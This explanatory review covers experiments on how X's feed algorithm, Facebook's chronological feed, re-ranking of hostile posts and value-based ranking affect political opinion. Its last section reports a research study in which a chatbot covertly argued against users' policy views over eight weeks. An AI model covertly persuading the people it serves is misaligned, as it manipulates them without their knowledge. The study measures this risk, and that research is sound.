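A small sample can't explain this, because this half of the study had three times as many participants as the other and narrower intervals. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team "did not expect the effects to be so clearly one-directional".

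On the three political questions, three of the four groups ended up close together. Anti-Zelensky sentiment, for example, was about 41% among people who had just switched to the algorithm, 41% among those who had used it all along and 40% among those who had just left it. It was 33% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. This is what one would expect if the algorithm moves opinions within weeks and they don't move back when people leave it.

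Analysing all 4,965 people together would have hidden the effect. When the two groups are weighted by size, the algorithmic feed raises the Republican-issues score by less than half a point on average, because including the larger group's results nearly eliminates the 4.7-point rise seen in the smaller group.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched on the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't, a difference of 3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0). The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change which accounts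 they followed in any category.

A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so new follows change it too. The extension recorded each person's chronological feed, even if they were using the algorithmic one. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5), a 60% rise, so someone who switched back would find a more conservative feed than before. These figures come from the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end, so they are imprecise.

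The researchers write that users keep following these accounts after switching the algorithm off, but they infer this from two different groups. People who switched it on followed new accounts, while people who switched it off, most of whom had probably used it for a long time, did not unfollow old ones. No participant switched it on and then off, yet The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* says the new following patterns endured after users switched back. To test that directly, researchers would have to give people the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away and survey them again some weeks later.

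Chronological users were also a year and a half older on average, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to balance these differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who change a default setting may have a stronger desire for control, which the surveys didn't measure, and may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such traits could contribute to the result.

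There is also a problem with their explanation. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, most chronological users had presumably seen it before they switched. If its influence lasts, it should already have affected them, and another seven weeks should have added less. Perhaps they had switched early, or the algorithm had changed since, as the platform had been sold less than a year before.

### What an off-switch experiment measures

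The asymmetry matters for every study that estimates an algorithm's influence by removing it. Such a study calculates:

*effect of switching off = opinions after leaving the algorithm − opinions after staying on it*

Both groups used the algorithm before the study began, so any earlier shift that lasts through the experiment cancels out when they are compared. The difference between the groups contains only the part of that shift that fades among those who leave the algorithm, plus any new shift among those who stay. Suppose the algorithm has already moved everyone by 0.12 standard deviations and adds nothing more. The table shows what a seven-week experiment would find at different rates of fading.

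| Influence that fades each week | Share left after seven weeks | Measured effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.00 |
| 1% | 93% | −0.01 |
| 10% | 48% | −0.06 |
| 50% | 1% | −0.12 |

The result would also be 0.00 if the algorithm had never influenced anyone, so the experiment can't distinguish permanent influence from no influence. It fully measures past influence only if that influence disappears within weeks.

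Switching off X's algorithmic feed moved the index of policy opinions 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval, calculated from the P-value, of about −0.03 to 0.06. If long-term users had earlier moved by the same 0.12 that the other half of the study found, no more than about a quarter of that shift could have faded in seven weeks, or 3–4% a week. This estimate is rough because the 0.12 is itself uncertain.

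### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment with chronological feeds measured only the effect of turning the algorithm off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to reverse-chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

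The X study offers a way to reconcile these results. If Facebook users had spent years adding friends and pages that the algorithm suggested, they would still see them in a chronological feed, and their opinions would not change. Gauthier and colleagues say this "helps explain" the Facebook result, but they have no data from Facebook, and they call for experiments that switch algorithms on at other platforms. Alternatively, Facebook's algorithm may have had no consistent political effect in 2020.

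*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the Facebook study, Guess and colleagues measured affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the start. An influence that faded by 10% a week would have lost about three-quarters of its strength after three months, and a large study should detect that loss. The Facebook result therefore suggests either that there was little influence to begin with or that it fades very slowly. Persistence may not be needed to explain the result for affective polarisation, because neither switch affected it on X.

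Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the idea of persistence better, since leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 experiment, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

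Experiments on individual users also leave out the algorithm's effect on the supply of posts. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may shape attitudes indirectly, because people produce more of the content it rewards. Someone on a chronological feed still reads posts by authors who write for the algorithm. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates moving everyone to a chronological feed. Engagement falls by 1.5 retweets per user on average and spreads more evenly across prominent accounts, though it rises in about a third of the simulated months. The simulated users see only prominent accounts they have already retweeted, so the model cannot capture the new follows that Gauthier and colleagues consider important.

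### Moving hostile posts up and down

Removing particular posts from the algorithmic feed has had a clearer effect than removing the algorithm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the ten-day re-ranking experiment on X, which *Science* published in 2025. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and all participants were Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For you" feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the posts people saw.

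After three days without any changes, the extension re-ranked the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the person's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

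| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, surveyed within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, surveyed within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth after the experiment to roughly three years of rising affective polarisation in the United States, but the intervals nearly reach zero. The two changes are about the same size even though one treatment altered exposure four times as much as the other, so the response may not be proportional to the number of posts. The effects on anger and sadness were not significant in the later survey. Participants answered that survey the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the change in warmth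 lasted.

People whose feeds were re-ranked to show fewer hostile posts had already been using the algorithmic feed, as had the X users who switched it off. Re-ranking changed people's feelings towards opponents within a week, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation from switching off the algorithmic feed. One probable reason is that re-ranking also demotes hostile posts from accounts people already follow, which the chronological feed keeps showing. Re-ranking also targets the content most likely to affect feelings towards opponents, while switching feeds changes news, entertainment and politics together.

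Neither treatment had a significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts drew more than non-political ones. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by removing hostile posts, at least over a week.

### Values in 715 people's feeds

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), published in August, compares what X's algorithm promotes with what users say they care about. A browser extension collected both feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model then rated the posts for the values they express, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, using a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately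 impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026), a report on the study, calls the promoted content "ragebait", but the researchers did not measure anger.

The researchers checked which values made a post more likely to reach the "For you" feed, using only posts from accounts each person followed. The algorithm promoted posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts expressing care for others, dependability and concern for nature. The researchers then ranked the 19 values by how strongly the algorithm promoted them and compared this order with each person's ranking, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

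| Compared with the person's stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the person follows | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promotes, all users | −0.15 |
| Posts the algorithm promotes, Democrats | −0.23 |
| Posts the algorithm promotes, Republicans | −0.04 |

People therefore follow accounts that broadly share their values, and the algorithm selects the posts that match those values less well. In a repeat of the study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and again negative for Democrats (−0.20).

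Epstein and colleagues suggest that the cause is replies. The posts people liked and reposted matched their stated values, but those that Democrats replied to did not, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the system would learn to show them more such posts, and their replies to those would reinforce the pattern. The evidence for this is thin, though, because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement overall, there were only about 65. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

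The loop would also make the X experiment harder to interpret. Someone's feed might show more conservative posts because they argue with conservatives or because they agree with them. Seeing more of these posts need not change the opinions of people who argue, which would be consistent with the weak response among Democrats in 2023.

Neither study describes the current feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that platforms can change their algorithms at any time without telling researchers. The News Minute article, by an academic who analysed engagement on X during the 2024 election, reports that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump that July, far more than views of other accounts' posts did. The evidence for longer periods is only observational. Theo Serlin, a political economist at King's College London, says in Straight Arrow News' *Social media like X changes your politics*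 that people who had used Twitter before Musk bought it later became more conservative relative to people who hadn't. That comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from other differences between users and non-users.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A longer experiment with chatbots found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

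| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. The same caution applies to studies of recommenders that make people watch political videos. Researchers can predict little from an effect per minute of exposure unless they also know how many minutes people would choose to watch.

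This experiment tests a chatbot, and a feed could have more influence for two reasons. The covert chatbot could argue only when a user's conversation reached the policy, which may have happened rarely, while a feed shows politics to people who didn't ask for it. A feed also leaves users following accounts that keep supplying posts. The seven weeks on X produced a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, about three and a half times the covert chatbot's, though on a different set of questions.

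The chatbot also argued against what each person already believed, whereas X's algorithm seems to have mainly shifted the views of Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages. A chatbot that quietly reinforced people's existing views would be a closer parallel, but none of the three groups used one.
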